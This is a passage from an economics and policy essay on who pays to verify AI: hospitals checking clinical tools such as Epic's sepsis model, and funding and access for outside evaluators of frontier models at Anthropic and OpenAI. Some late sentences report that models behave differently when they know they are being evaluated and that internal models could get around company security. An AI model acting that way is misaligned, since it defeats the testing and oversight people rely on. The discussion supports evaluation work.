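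If a tool lowered an average-sized hospital's chance of a penalty from 30% to 20%, it would save the hospital $34,000 a year on average. If the hospital also lost $8,084 on each complication it prevented, the average for the southern hospitals, preventing about four complications a year would cancel that saving.

### What share of the benefit does the hospital keep?

In the adoption condition, *a* is the buyer's share of a tool's total benefit. If each prevented complication is worth $50,000 in total, as in the basic example, the southern hospitals' figures give a rough range for *a*.

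| Situation | Hospital's gain from preventing one complication | Share of the benefit (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance, bed stays empty | −$39,017 | −78% |
| Average patient, bed stays empty | −$8,084 | −16% |
| Medicare, bed stays empty | −$1,749 | −3% |
| Average patient, one more patient uses the bed | −$442 | −1% |
| Average patient, three more patients use the bed | +$14,842 | +30% |
| Payment doesn't change with complications | +$22,298 | +45% |

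At most about three would fit, since three or four short surgical stays take 11 days. The last row describes capitation, or a packaged payment that never rises.

In the basic example, a hospital needs a share of at least 20% to buy the tool, so only the hospitals in the last two rows would buy it. In the first four rows the share is negative, so the hospital would lose money even if the tool were free, and it would lose more with a more effective tool. Competition among vendors, which MedPAC relies on to lower prices, can't solve that problem.

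Margins influence hospitals less than this implies. Infections were falling before Medicare penalised hospitals for them, and complications in Michigan fell steadily regardless of Medicare's policies. Doctors and nurses want their patients to recover, and hospitals care about their reputations. But a hospital must still pay for a $200,000 licence each year, and these figures suggest that savings on complications often won't cover the cost.

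It is also unclear how well surgical complications represent the errors that AI tools prevent. An infection after surgery raises costs during the same stay. When a radiologist misses a cancer, the expensive treatment comes months or years later, perhaps at another hospital, and the first hospital saves nothing by catching it sooner. For such errors, *a* is probably close to zero, apart from liability, and a hospital that also treats the advanced cancers may earn more than if it had caught them early.

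### Margins in trials of AI

Trials of tools that reduce errors could settle the uncertainty about AI if they also measured hospitals' margins. Recent studies have come close to this.

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) studied software that helps emergency departments decide which patients to see first, using 170,723 visits to three departments before and after its introduction. In a crowded department, software that let staff treat 5% more patients would break even at $66.02 a visit by a hospital manager's way of counting costs, but at $4.69 by the usual method in policy research. The fourteenfold difference comes entirely from how costs are counted, much as the dispute over surgery comes largely from fixed costs. The study valued the increase in patients treated, not errors prevented. Levin and two of the co-authors work for Danaher Diagnostics.

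A clinical trial at the University of Wisconsin tested AI that screens hospital patients for opioid use disorder. Among patients who saw an addiction specialist, those whom the AI had identified had 47% lower odds of returning to hospital within 30 days than those whom staff had referred. UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* puts the savings in health care spending at nearly $109,000. But a hospital also loses the insurer's payment for each readmission it avoids, so it could have lost money overall if its beds stayed empty.

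*Economic analysis of an AI-enabled ECG alert system* (Hsieh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had a better starting point, a randomised trial in which software that reads electrocardiograms and alerts doctors reduced deaths among hospital patients. An economic analysis of such a trial can compare the cost of care with and without the tool. To work out how much of any saving the hospital keeps, it would also need the hospital's revenue from each patient.

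Another randomised trial, of an AI risk score that staff could see continuously, recorded both charges and costs for 10,422 hospital patients. But charges are list prices, and most insurers pay much less. To calculate a separate value of *a* for each payer, researchers would need the amount each insurer actually paid, the variable cost of each stay, and a record of whether another patient took the bed. Hospitals already have these data in their billing and accounting systems, so adding them to a trial would cost little compared with the trial itself.

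## Who pays to check that a hospital's AI still works

A trial shows how a tool performed in the participating hospitals while it ran. A hospital that buys the tool later has different patients and equipment, and both will change. The hospital needs to check that the tool works there and keeps working, but payment for using a tool rarely covers these checks. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* (Changaris and Niameh, 2026), a review of research and policy documents, concludes that the costs of installing and monitoring AI fall heavily on health systems and warns that this could widen the gap between rich and poor providers.

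### What checking involves

Checking starts with local validation, in which the hospital runs the software on its own patients without showing clinicians the results, then compares the predictions with what happened to those patients. For a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, staff must agree on what counts as sepsis, find the patients who had it, and count how many the software flagged in time to help. They also count the false alarms and decide how high a score should trigger an alert.

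Staff then repeat the counts for different groups of patients, because a good overall figure can hide errors that affect one group. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software used predicted spending to estimate how ill patients were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

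After installing an AI tool, the hospital has to monitor it for decline. Ravi Parikh, who co-wrote the stroke software article discussed earlier, studied an algorithm that identified cancer patients likely to die soon, so that doctors could ask about their wishes. During the pandemic it became about 7 percentage points worse at identifying them. A doctor who receives no alert can't tell that one was due, so someone has to keep comparing the algorithm's predictions with outcomes.

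When an error reaches a patient, staff also have to work out whether the software, its input data or the clinician's response was at fault. Medicare already gives doctors some credit for this work. According to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*, a practice qualifies by adding a field for AI-related events, including near misses, to its safety reporting system and documenting how it looks for causes and how it plans to prevent a repeat.

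Few figures have been published on what these checks cost. At Stanford, auditing two models for reliability and fairness took 115 hours of staff time, spread over eight to ten months. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $5,750 a model, a small sum compared with a $200,000 licence. But a hospital that audited 50 models every year would need about 2,900 hours, or one and a half full-time employees, not counting time spent investigating incidents. Those employees would also need the right skills. In 2024 Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he did not believe that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

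### The Epic sepsis model

Epic sells the electronic record system that many of the largest American hospitals use. By 2021 hundreds of hospitals had adopted its model for predicting sepsis. Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

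In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. It would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, about one in eight of which involved sepsis.

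Many of the patients it caught were already receiving treatment. Only 183 had not received antibiotics on time, so staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 hospital stays to find one such patient.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The researchers also defined sepsis differently from Epic, which may explain part of the gap. Neither point makes the test less useful to a buyer. If the model needs tuning before it works, the hospital has to pay for the tuning as well as the licence.

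The 2021 figures are for an old version of Epic's model. In 2022 the company overhauled it, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. That should improve accuracy, but it gives each hospital more work.

In 2024 another Michigan team found that the older version's accuracy depended on when it made its predictions. It ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the team counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 62% of the time for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill came from information that existed because doctors already suspected an infection, which a hospital that tested only overall accuracy would have missed.

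A single test before installation would not have been enough either. In the first weeks of the pandemic, sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals using the model rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020.

### How many hospitals test their models

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. They found that 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their electronic records. Among the hospitals that used models, 61% tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias. So about a quarter of all hospitals used predictive models without reporting a local test of accuracy.

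Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had higher operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built models themselves. Patients at poor hospitals need this testing more, because those hospitals are more likely to rely on ready-made models, which developers often train on patients from large, well-funded centres.

A newer federal analysis suggests that testing has become more common. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82% reported evaluating it for accuracy, 74% reported evaluating it for bias, and 79% reported evaluating it after installation. The two analyses may not count the same answers as an evaluation, so the rise could be smaller than it looks. Both also rely on self-reports, and a hospital that ran one quick comparison could give the same answer as one that monitored every model monthly. Independent hospitals were still much less likely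 to use predictive AI (37%) than hospitals in larger systems (86%).

### What a check is worth to the hospital

Checking has its own wrong-pocket problem. Suppose the hospital in the basic example receives $10 a scan, so that it breaks even on a tool that works. Each year there is a 10% chance that something, perhaps a new scanner, stops the tool from working. A $30,000 check would reveal the fault, and the vendor would repair it for free. The repair would restore $1,000,000 a year in benefits, of which the hospital keeps $100,000. The check therefore has an expected value of $100,000 to everyone combined but only $10,000 to the hospital, so the hospital won't pay for it.

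The way insurers pay for the tool can make this worse. If the vendor can't repair the fault, the hospital can only cancel the licence. That would save it $200,000 a year, but it would lose the payments for 10,000 scans.

| Payment per scan | Yearly gain from finding out and cancelling |
|---|---|
| None | +$200,000 |
| $10 | +$100,000 |
| $18 | +$20,000 |
| $50 | −$300,000 |

A hospital that is paid $50 each time it uses an AI tool on a scan loses that income if it discovers the tool is useless and stops using it. Most hospitals would stop using a tool they knew had failed, but they would have a financial reason not to check. Payment for results gives a financial reason to check, because a participant in ACCESS risks losing part of its fee if its software stops working.

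### Why one hospital's findings help others

Some faults are in the product itself, so a check at one hospital can reveal a problem that matters to all the others using it. After Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in the software at one health system, its manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same problem.

Suppose 100 hospitals use the tool in the example and the possible fault is in the product itself. One $30,000 check would be worth $1 million to the hospitals and $10 million to everybody. If the hospitals split the cost of the check equally, each would pay $300. But each hospital does better if another one pays for the check and shares the result, so they may all wait.

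One hospital's check helps other hospitals only if they hear about the result. A vendor whose product fails at one hospital could lose sales at many others, so it has a strong reason to keep the finding private. Some of its reasons may be fair, since a poor result can come from badly recorded data or a faulty installation, and publishing it could harm a good product. Federal rules limit how far developers of certified health record software can stop customers from discussing its safety, but not all AI products are software of this kind. Hospitals may also prefer to keep results private, because a written record of a known fault could help a patient who sues.

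Public agencies can also fail to disclose problems with AI. WISeR, a six-state Medicare pilot, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve care in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the pilot's first three months, CMS, which runs Medicare, sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, but did not announce this. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, bringing the total to 84%. The AI had not necessarily made errors on those requests, because software can properly leave uncertain cases to a clinician, but anyone thinking of buying a similar system would want to know how many there were.

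### Does every hospital have to check for itself?

Alexey Youssef and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that repeated local validation should replace the usual practice of testing a model once at an outside hospital. Patients, equipment and record-keeping differ between hospitals and change over time, so a model that passes at one hospital may fail at another. For example, a study of the Epic model at nine hospitals in one network found that it performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

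This is a good argument against relying on shared tests alone, but not against sharing them. If the 10% risk in the example were made up of a 4% chance of a fault in the product and a 6% chance of a fault at each site, one shared check for the product fault would be worth $4 million across the 100 hospitals. A local check for the site fault would be worth $60,000 at each hospital, still twice its cost, though the hospital would receive only $6,000 of that. Both kinds of check are worth having, and each detects faults that the other misses.

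A small hospital alone has too few patients to tell whether a model works worse for a minority group, just as it has too few cases to learn much about rare errors. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis patients on average, and a small hospital has 10 such patients a year from a minority group. In any one year, the share caught in that group could easily be anywhere from 30% to 90% by chance. Combining data from 100 such hospitals would give 1,000 patients in the group and a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The combined figure would reveal a fault common to the hospitals, but not whether one of them was unusual.

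Hospitals can share testing methods as well as results. In 2024 Epic released free software that helps hospitals test models on their own data. Each hospital still needs staff to run the tests and act on the results, but it doesn't have to design the tests.

### Vendors and the end of the federal disclosure rule

The hospital pays for checking by default. A vendor could often do part of the work more cheaply, because it knows how it built the model and can compare results across customers. Hospitals would still pay through the vendor's prices, but they would share the cost of work that each would otherwise do separately. The drawback is that the vendor would be judging its own product.

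Federal policy had given vendors part of this job. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, certifies electronic record software. From January 2025 it required developers to manage the risks of each predictive tool they supplied and to disclose 31 facts about it, including its training data, how well it performed and how they would monitor it. These requirements applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), so they did not cover every product a hospital might buy.

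ONC ends both requirements on 28 December 2026. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), is meant to reduce the burden on developers and give them more time for their customers' needs. Officials also argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures. Healthcare Dive reported that, at the proposal stage, the department said it had no public evidence that the requirement had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data.

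That lack of evidence means little, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year. Clinicians were also not the main readers. Nonalgorithmic points out that hospitals' purchasing and safety teams used the disclosures to decide what to buy and later to compare a tool's performance with the vendor's promises. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. Removing the disclosures accounts for only part of that, because the rule also removes 14 unrelated certification criteria.

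Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large system has the lawyers and bargaining power to insist, while a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Hospitals also repeat one another's work. If 500 hospitals each spend 20 hours getting the same information about one product, they use 10,000 hours on something the vendor could have written down once.

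### Shared laboratories and accreditation

In June 2026, federal health officials said the health sector had asked them for support with governance and with evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

Around the start of 2024, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, and officials from the FDA and ONC published a plan in *JAMA* for a national network of assurance laboratories. The laboratories would test products on data from several health systems and share the results, so that each hospital would not have to start from nothing. Nigam Shah and Michael Pencina, who co-wrote the plan, had also co-written the *Nature Medicine* article in favour of local validation, which suggests that they saw shared laboratories and local validation as complementary.

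The plan ran into objections about who would run the laboratories. CHAI's members included Microsoft and large academic hospitals that develop AI themselves, and Republican members of Congress worried that big organisations would judge smaller competitors. The Trump administration did not take up the plan, and in 2025 the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, publicly distanced the department from the coalition. CHAI turned to voluntary guides and standard descriptions of AI products. The conflict of interest was real, but after the plan failed, small hospitals still had too few cases to check their AI themselves.

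In September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, published guidance advising hospitals to set up AI governance, test for bias, monitor quality after installation, and report AI-related safety events confidentially to outside organisations. Confidential reporting could reduce hospitals' fear of lawsuits, but other buyers would benefit fully only if the reports identified the product.

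The guidance is voluntary. If the Joint Commission made monitoring a condition of accreditation, hospitals would have a strong reason to do it, because they use accreditation to qualify for Medicare. But they would still have to pay for it, and the hospitals that test least are often those with the thinnest margins. Some might comply by giving up useful tools.

### Medicare's credit for monitoring AI

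Medicare will soon pay doctors a little for this work. The Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS) raises or lowers a doctor's Medicare fees according to a yearly score. In July 2026 CMS proposed awarding points for establishing AI governance and monitoring. MDinteractive's *2027 QPP Proposed Rule* lists this activity among those CMS kept in its final rule of 4 November. The activity starts in 2027 and will affect payments in 2029.

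Under the proposed wording, doctors could qualify if they "establish policies for evaluating and monitoring AI tools" or helped to develop or refine AI resources. HCC Buddy's *CMS proposes a MIPS activity for AI governance* (2026) notes that the description did not specify who should do the monitoring or what a policy must contain. A practice could apparently earn the same credit for a short document as for a thorough audit, and it would not have to share what it found.

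The money is also modest. Improvement activities, the category that includes this one, make up 15% of the score, according to HFMA's *Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule for 2027 Summary Part III* (2026). In July CMS estimated a median bonus of about 0.83% for doctors who receive one. For a doctor with $200,000 a year in Medicare fees, that is $1,660 for the entire score. The points could matter more to a doctor close to the 75-point threshold, because scores below it bring a penalty. The median penalty is 2.62%, or $5,240 on the same fees.

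But doctors need only one or two improvement activities for full marks and can choose from a long list, which in 2027 will also include conversations about end-of-life care. A doctor who already has full marks earns no more credit for adding AI monitoring. The credit is therefore most likely to reward practices that were monitoring their tools anyway, or that find a written AI policy easier than the alternatives. The credit also goes to doctors, so a hospital that pays for the checks benefits directly only if it employs those doctors.

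## Who pays for AI assurance now, and who benefits

Doctors can earn a small credit from Medicare for monitoring clinical AI. AI developers have no insurer to bill, so an audit of their systems happens only if the developer, a donor, a government or a customer pays for it. Many of these systems are general-purpose models, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Hospitals, banks and programmers use them, and so do criminals, so an audit benefits many more people than a hospital's check on its own software.

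### Who gains from an audit

The developer benefits when an audit lets it fix a fault before the fault leads to a lawsuit or a scandal. A good result can also help the developer sell to cautious customers. Those customers benefit because they can avoid a bad product, or use a flawed one more carefully, without each repeating the tests.

Rivals benefit from a company's audit in less obvious ways. They can copy the auditor's methods once these are public, and if the audit prevents an accident, they avoid some of the damage the accident would have done to the industry's reputation. They can also lose customers to a competitor with a clean audit.

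The remaining gains go to people who never chose to use the system. For example, an audit that leads a developer to improve its AI model's safeguards makes it less likely that a criminal will use the model to break into a bank's computers and steal customers' savings. But those customers have no contract with the developer, and most would never know about the audit.

Suppose a $2 million audit would lower the chance of a $1 billion harm by one percentage point, which makes it worth $10 million. The developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, so the audit is worth $1 million to it, and it doesn't buy one. It would break even if it bore a fifth. The other nine-tenths of the harm would fall as follows.

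| Who would bear the harm | Share | Gain from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 10% | $1,000,000 |
| Its customers | 25% | $2,500,000 |
| Its rivals | 5% | $500,000 |
| People who never chose to use the system | 60% | $6,000,000 |

Together, the customers gain more than the $2 million the audit costs. But if there are 500 of them, each gains $5,000 on average, so none will pay for the audit alone. The developer could spread the cost across them by charging more for an audited product, but it can't collect from the people in the last row this way.

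The fee may also be the smaller part of what an audit costs the developer. If there is a 5% chance that the auditors find a fault that delays a release, and the delay would cost the developer $50 million, the expected cost of delay is $2.5 million. The developer would therefore refuse the audit even if somebody else paid the whole fee. The audit would still leave society $5.5 million better off after subtracting the fee and the expected cost of delay.

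The $10 million also depends on the developer acting on the auditors' findings. If the developer ignores them, customers can still use the audit as a warning, but everybody else benefits much less.

### Where the money comes from

Developers fund some assurance directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, either money or free use of its models, and that some decline. Payment never depends on the results. At the time, assessors needed OpenAI's approval before publishing.

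Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers' intentions, generally charges fair market value for its work, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. In January 2026 it announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It cited fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations, which it thought would be hard to meet as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026).

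The largest sums come from a partnership between Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company believes pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the biggest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. A firm that has built part of its business on a product may hesitate to criticise it, and experiments with auditors in other industries suggest that such ties matter. But Accenture's own clients would blame it if it missed a serious fault.

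Philanthropy pays for evaluators who want to avoid financial ties to AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI, relies mainly on donations. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. It now also turns down gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, but in an earlier post its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to some donations from such employees, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

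Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, does accept donations from employees of AI companies. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* shows that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. These donors get no control over what Transluce publishes. But many employees of AI companies own shares in them, so their donations are less separate from the industry than ordinary philanthropy. Publishing the figures lets readers judge this conflict of interest for themselves. METR's rule avoids the conflict but leaves it with fewer potential donors.

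Philanthropic budgets are small next to Anthropic's plans. METR estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. Anthropic's $1 billion averages $200 million a year, 40 times the amount for one of those lines. Donors can give more, though. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving to Epoch, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI.

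Governments also pay for AI assurance. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before their release. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute also donates to METR, which earns a small part of its income by advising the European Union's AI Office.

Public funding also has a wrong-pocket problem, because British taxpayers pay to test models that American companies sell worldwide. Britain produces about 3% of the world's output. If the $10 million in benefits from the $2 million audit were divided in proportion to output, Britain would receive about $300,000. The institute's work could still be worth its cost to Britain alone, since the country has a lot to lose from a major cyberattack. But other governments share the benefits, so they have a reason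 to wait for Britain to pay.

### The British market

Customers pay for assurance either directly or through the price of an audited product. The best figures on this wider market come from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) counted 524 firms that sold AI assurance in Britain, with about 12,500 employees. It estimated that they added about £1.01 billion to the economy, and that this could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035 if barriers to growth fell. Reaching that figure would take growth of about 18% a year.

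The total shows that many businesses will pay for some kind of assurance, but it provides little information about the testing of the most powerful models. Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in AI assurance. The market also includes services such as checking recruitment software for bias, where the customer may be sued over mistakes.

The department found that many potential buyers knew too little about the risks of AI to see why they needed assurance. Those who wanted it had trouble judging its quality, and different industries and countries used different terms for the same thing. In a 2025 plan for the market, the department identified two more problems, a shortage of skills and assessors' limited access to information about the systems they assess. It also announced an £11 million fund to develop new assurance methods.

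Difficulty in judging quality does the most damage, because it can lead developers to choose a superficial audit over a thorough one. Suppose the customers in the example would pay up to $2.5 million more in total for an audited product. The thorough audit would bring the developer $1 million in avoided harm and $2.5 million in higher prices, which leaves $1.5 million after the $2 million fee. A superficial audit that costs $50,000 and finds nothing would leave $2.45 million if customers couldn't tell the difference. Customers who discovered this might refuse to pay extra for any audit, even a thorough one.

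### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators have usually tested models without seeing much of how a company builds or uses them. Anthropic argues that embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, can observe a model during training, speak to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help attackers or is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see this information and publish their conclusions.

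In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team what it calls "employee-like" access. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto what they publish, though it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. METR accepts no money from AI companies, so its donors in effect pay for an examination of one of the industry's best-funded companies.

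OpenAI followed in November with a pilot programme involving four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

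The terms differ from one evaluator to another.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the evaluators | METR, from donations | Transluce, while OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Apollo generally charges market value |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, tests and records for six weeks | Selected models, training data and records for four months |
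| Limits on publication | The company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings | The company can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models | The company can request redactions of confidential information |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account. Transluce's staff will see models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. They can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve each person on the team. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

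Evaluators working inside a company learn a lot from conversations, and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI covers when it can publish what it learns this way. As Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

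METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication, under the rules in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Redactions and delays affect some beneficiaries more than others. If a confidential finding leads OpenAI to fix a fault, everyone the fault would have harmed still benefits. But customers comparing products and legislators writing laws can use only what the evaluators publish. A report that reaches them six months late may describe a model the company has already replaced.

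Goodfire's work is closer to an ordinary business service. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. A developer has good reason to buy this kind of help, but less reason to welcome an evaluator whose main audience is the public.

By December there was already a dispute over access. Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect such behavior (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Mowshowitz gives OpenAI some credit for running the pilots voluntarily, but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise.

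Transluce charges OpenAI nothing, yet OpenAI still limits what Transluce can see and publish. This suggests the fee is not the main obstacle to outside evaluation, at least for a company of that size. Some of OpenAI's caution is reasonable, since each additional person with access to training secrets increases the risk of a leak. The company may also fear what evaluators will find. A grant to cover the evaluators' salaries would address neither concern.

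### Will checking become the scarce input?

Christian Catalini and his co-authors expect the shortage of assurance to get worse. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of having a human verify the result. Automation costs fall with more computing power and accumulated knowledge. Verification costs rise when people have to wait a long time to learn whether the work was right, and when few experts can judge it. They argue that chatbots and image generators sold early because people can check the output at a glance. The work of an agent that runs alone for days is much harder to check.

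Catalini and his co-authors predict "unverified deployment", in which companies skip human checks rather than slow down for them, and hidden risks build up.

In a hypothetical example, a consultant charges $10,000 to write a report and an expert charges $1,000 to check it, so checking is 9% of the total. If AI writes the report for $10 and the expert's fee stays the same, checking becomes 99% of the total. Suppose errors in an unchecked report cause $3,000 of harm on average, and the company using the report bears $300 of that. The company will skip the check, because it would pay $1,000 to save $300.

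A company's decision whether to check a report doesn't depend on what the report cost to write. But cheap AI leads companies to commission reports that nobody would have commissioned before. A report worth $500 to the company was a bad purchase at $10,000. At $10, the company makes $190 if it skips the check, after subtracting its $300 share of the harm, but loses money if it pays for a check. So the amount of unchecked work grows even if companies are no more careless with each report than they used to be.

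The premise that AI will do longer tasks is well supported. METR's *Why donate?* describes research finding that the length of tasks AI agents could complete doubled about every seven months over six years, and in November 2026 METR put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. Many American hospitals use predictive models without reporting a local test, which also fits the prediction that AI will be deployed without verification.

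Checking is less certain to become more expensive. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof for almost nothing, however long the proof took to find. Apollo is building software to monitor AI agents, and Transluce makes tools for analysing their behaviour. If AI reduces the cost of the expert's work on each report from $1,000 to $100, the company in the example will pay for the check, because it saves $300. Somebody then has to establish that the AI checker is reliable, but can do so once for many reports.

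Auditors can also check a random sample instead of every task. If they examine 3,000 tasks and find no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. The same sample is enough whether the system does a hundred thousand tasks a year or a hundred million. But they would need to examine about three million tasks without finding a failure to establish a rate below one in a million, which is a serious limitation when a single failure could be catastrophic.

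Sampling also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. A model that recognises a test can pass every sample and still fail in use. This is a stronger reason than task length to expect verification to be expensive.

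Experts are scarce now, partly because developers want to hire the same people. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruitment, especially given rapidly rising pay at AI companies. But scarcity doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for more assurance. The audit in the example is worth $10 million, but a developer that counts only its own losses will offer no more than $1 million. Even if Catalini and his co-authors are right that verification will limit how safely companies can use AI, verification could still attract too little money.

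### Are customers, reputation and insurers enough?

Some developers may already have enough reason to buy assurance. Business customers routinely ask cloud computing companies for an independent security audit, and the companies pay for one because they would otherwise lose sales. The developer in the example could do the same by recovering only 40% of its customers' $2.5 million gain through higher prices. That $1 million and its own $1 million would cover the fee.

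The result changes if more of the harm falls on strangers. Suppose customers would bear 5% of it instead of 25%, and people who never chose to use the system would bear 80%. The audit would still be worth $10 million, but even if the developer recovered the customers' entire gain, it would get only $1.5 million. That is less than the $2 million fee, so it wouldn't buy the audit.

Commercial pressure therefore works best at preventing harm to the customer. A business notices when an AI agent deletes its files or leaks its data, knows whose product did it, and can switch to a competitor. Concern for reputation also protects some people who aren't customers, because a well-publicised accident can drive away customers who weren't hurt. Insurers that cover the developer's liability add to the pressure, as malpractice insurers did in anaesthesia, but they have little reason to care about harm that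 the developer can't be made to pay for.

These incentives are weak when victims can't trace the harm to the developer. A job applicant rejected by a biased model may never learn that a model was involved. A fraud victim may know that the criminal used AI, but not whose. The developer's sales and reputation then hardly suffer, and its insurer receives no claim.

Very large harms create a different problem, because a company can't lose more than it has. A developer worth $2 billion would bear at most 2% of a $100 billion disaster. An audit that lowered the chance of such a disaster by one percentage point would be worth $1 billion to society but at most $20 million to the developer. The developer would pay $2 million for that reduction in risk but not $50 million, even though society would get back 20 times the higher price. Developers are therefore likely to buy some assurance against disasters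 of this size, but far too little.

Customers also can't pressure a developer over a model it hasn't released. Companies use their newest models internally, where a model could help train its successor or get around the company's security. Embedded evaluators can examine such models, and Transluce will have access to at least one at OpenAI. But Transluce can't publish the results under its agreement, so customers and insurers will learn nothing from them.

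## Which ways of paying would suit AI assurance

A hospital that buys stroke software wants it to work, but a company that buys an audit of itself may prefer a favourable report to an accurate one. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that finds too many faults may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Extra money can therefore buy more audits without making them more accurate. The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factory audits and bond ratings.

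### Pollution audits in Gujarat

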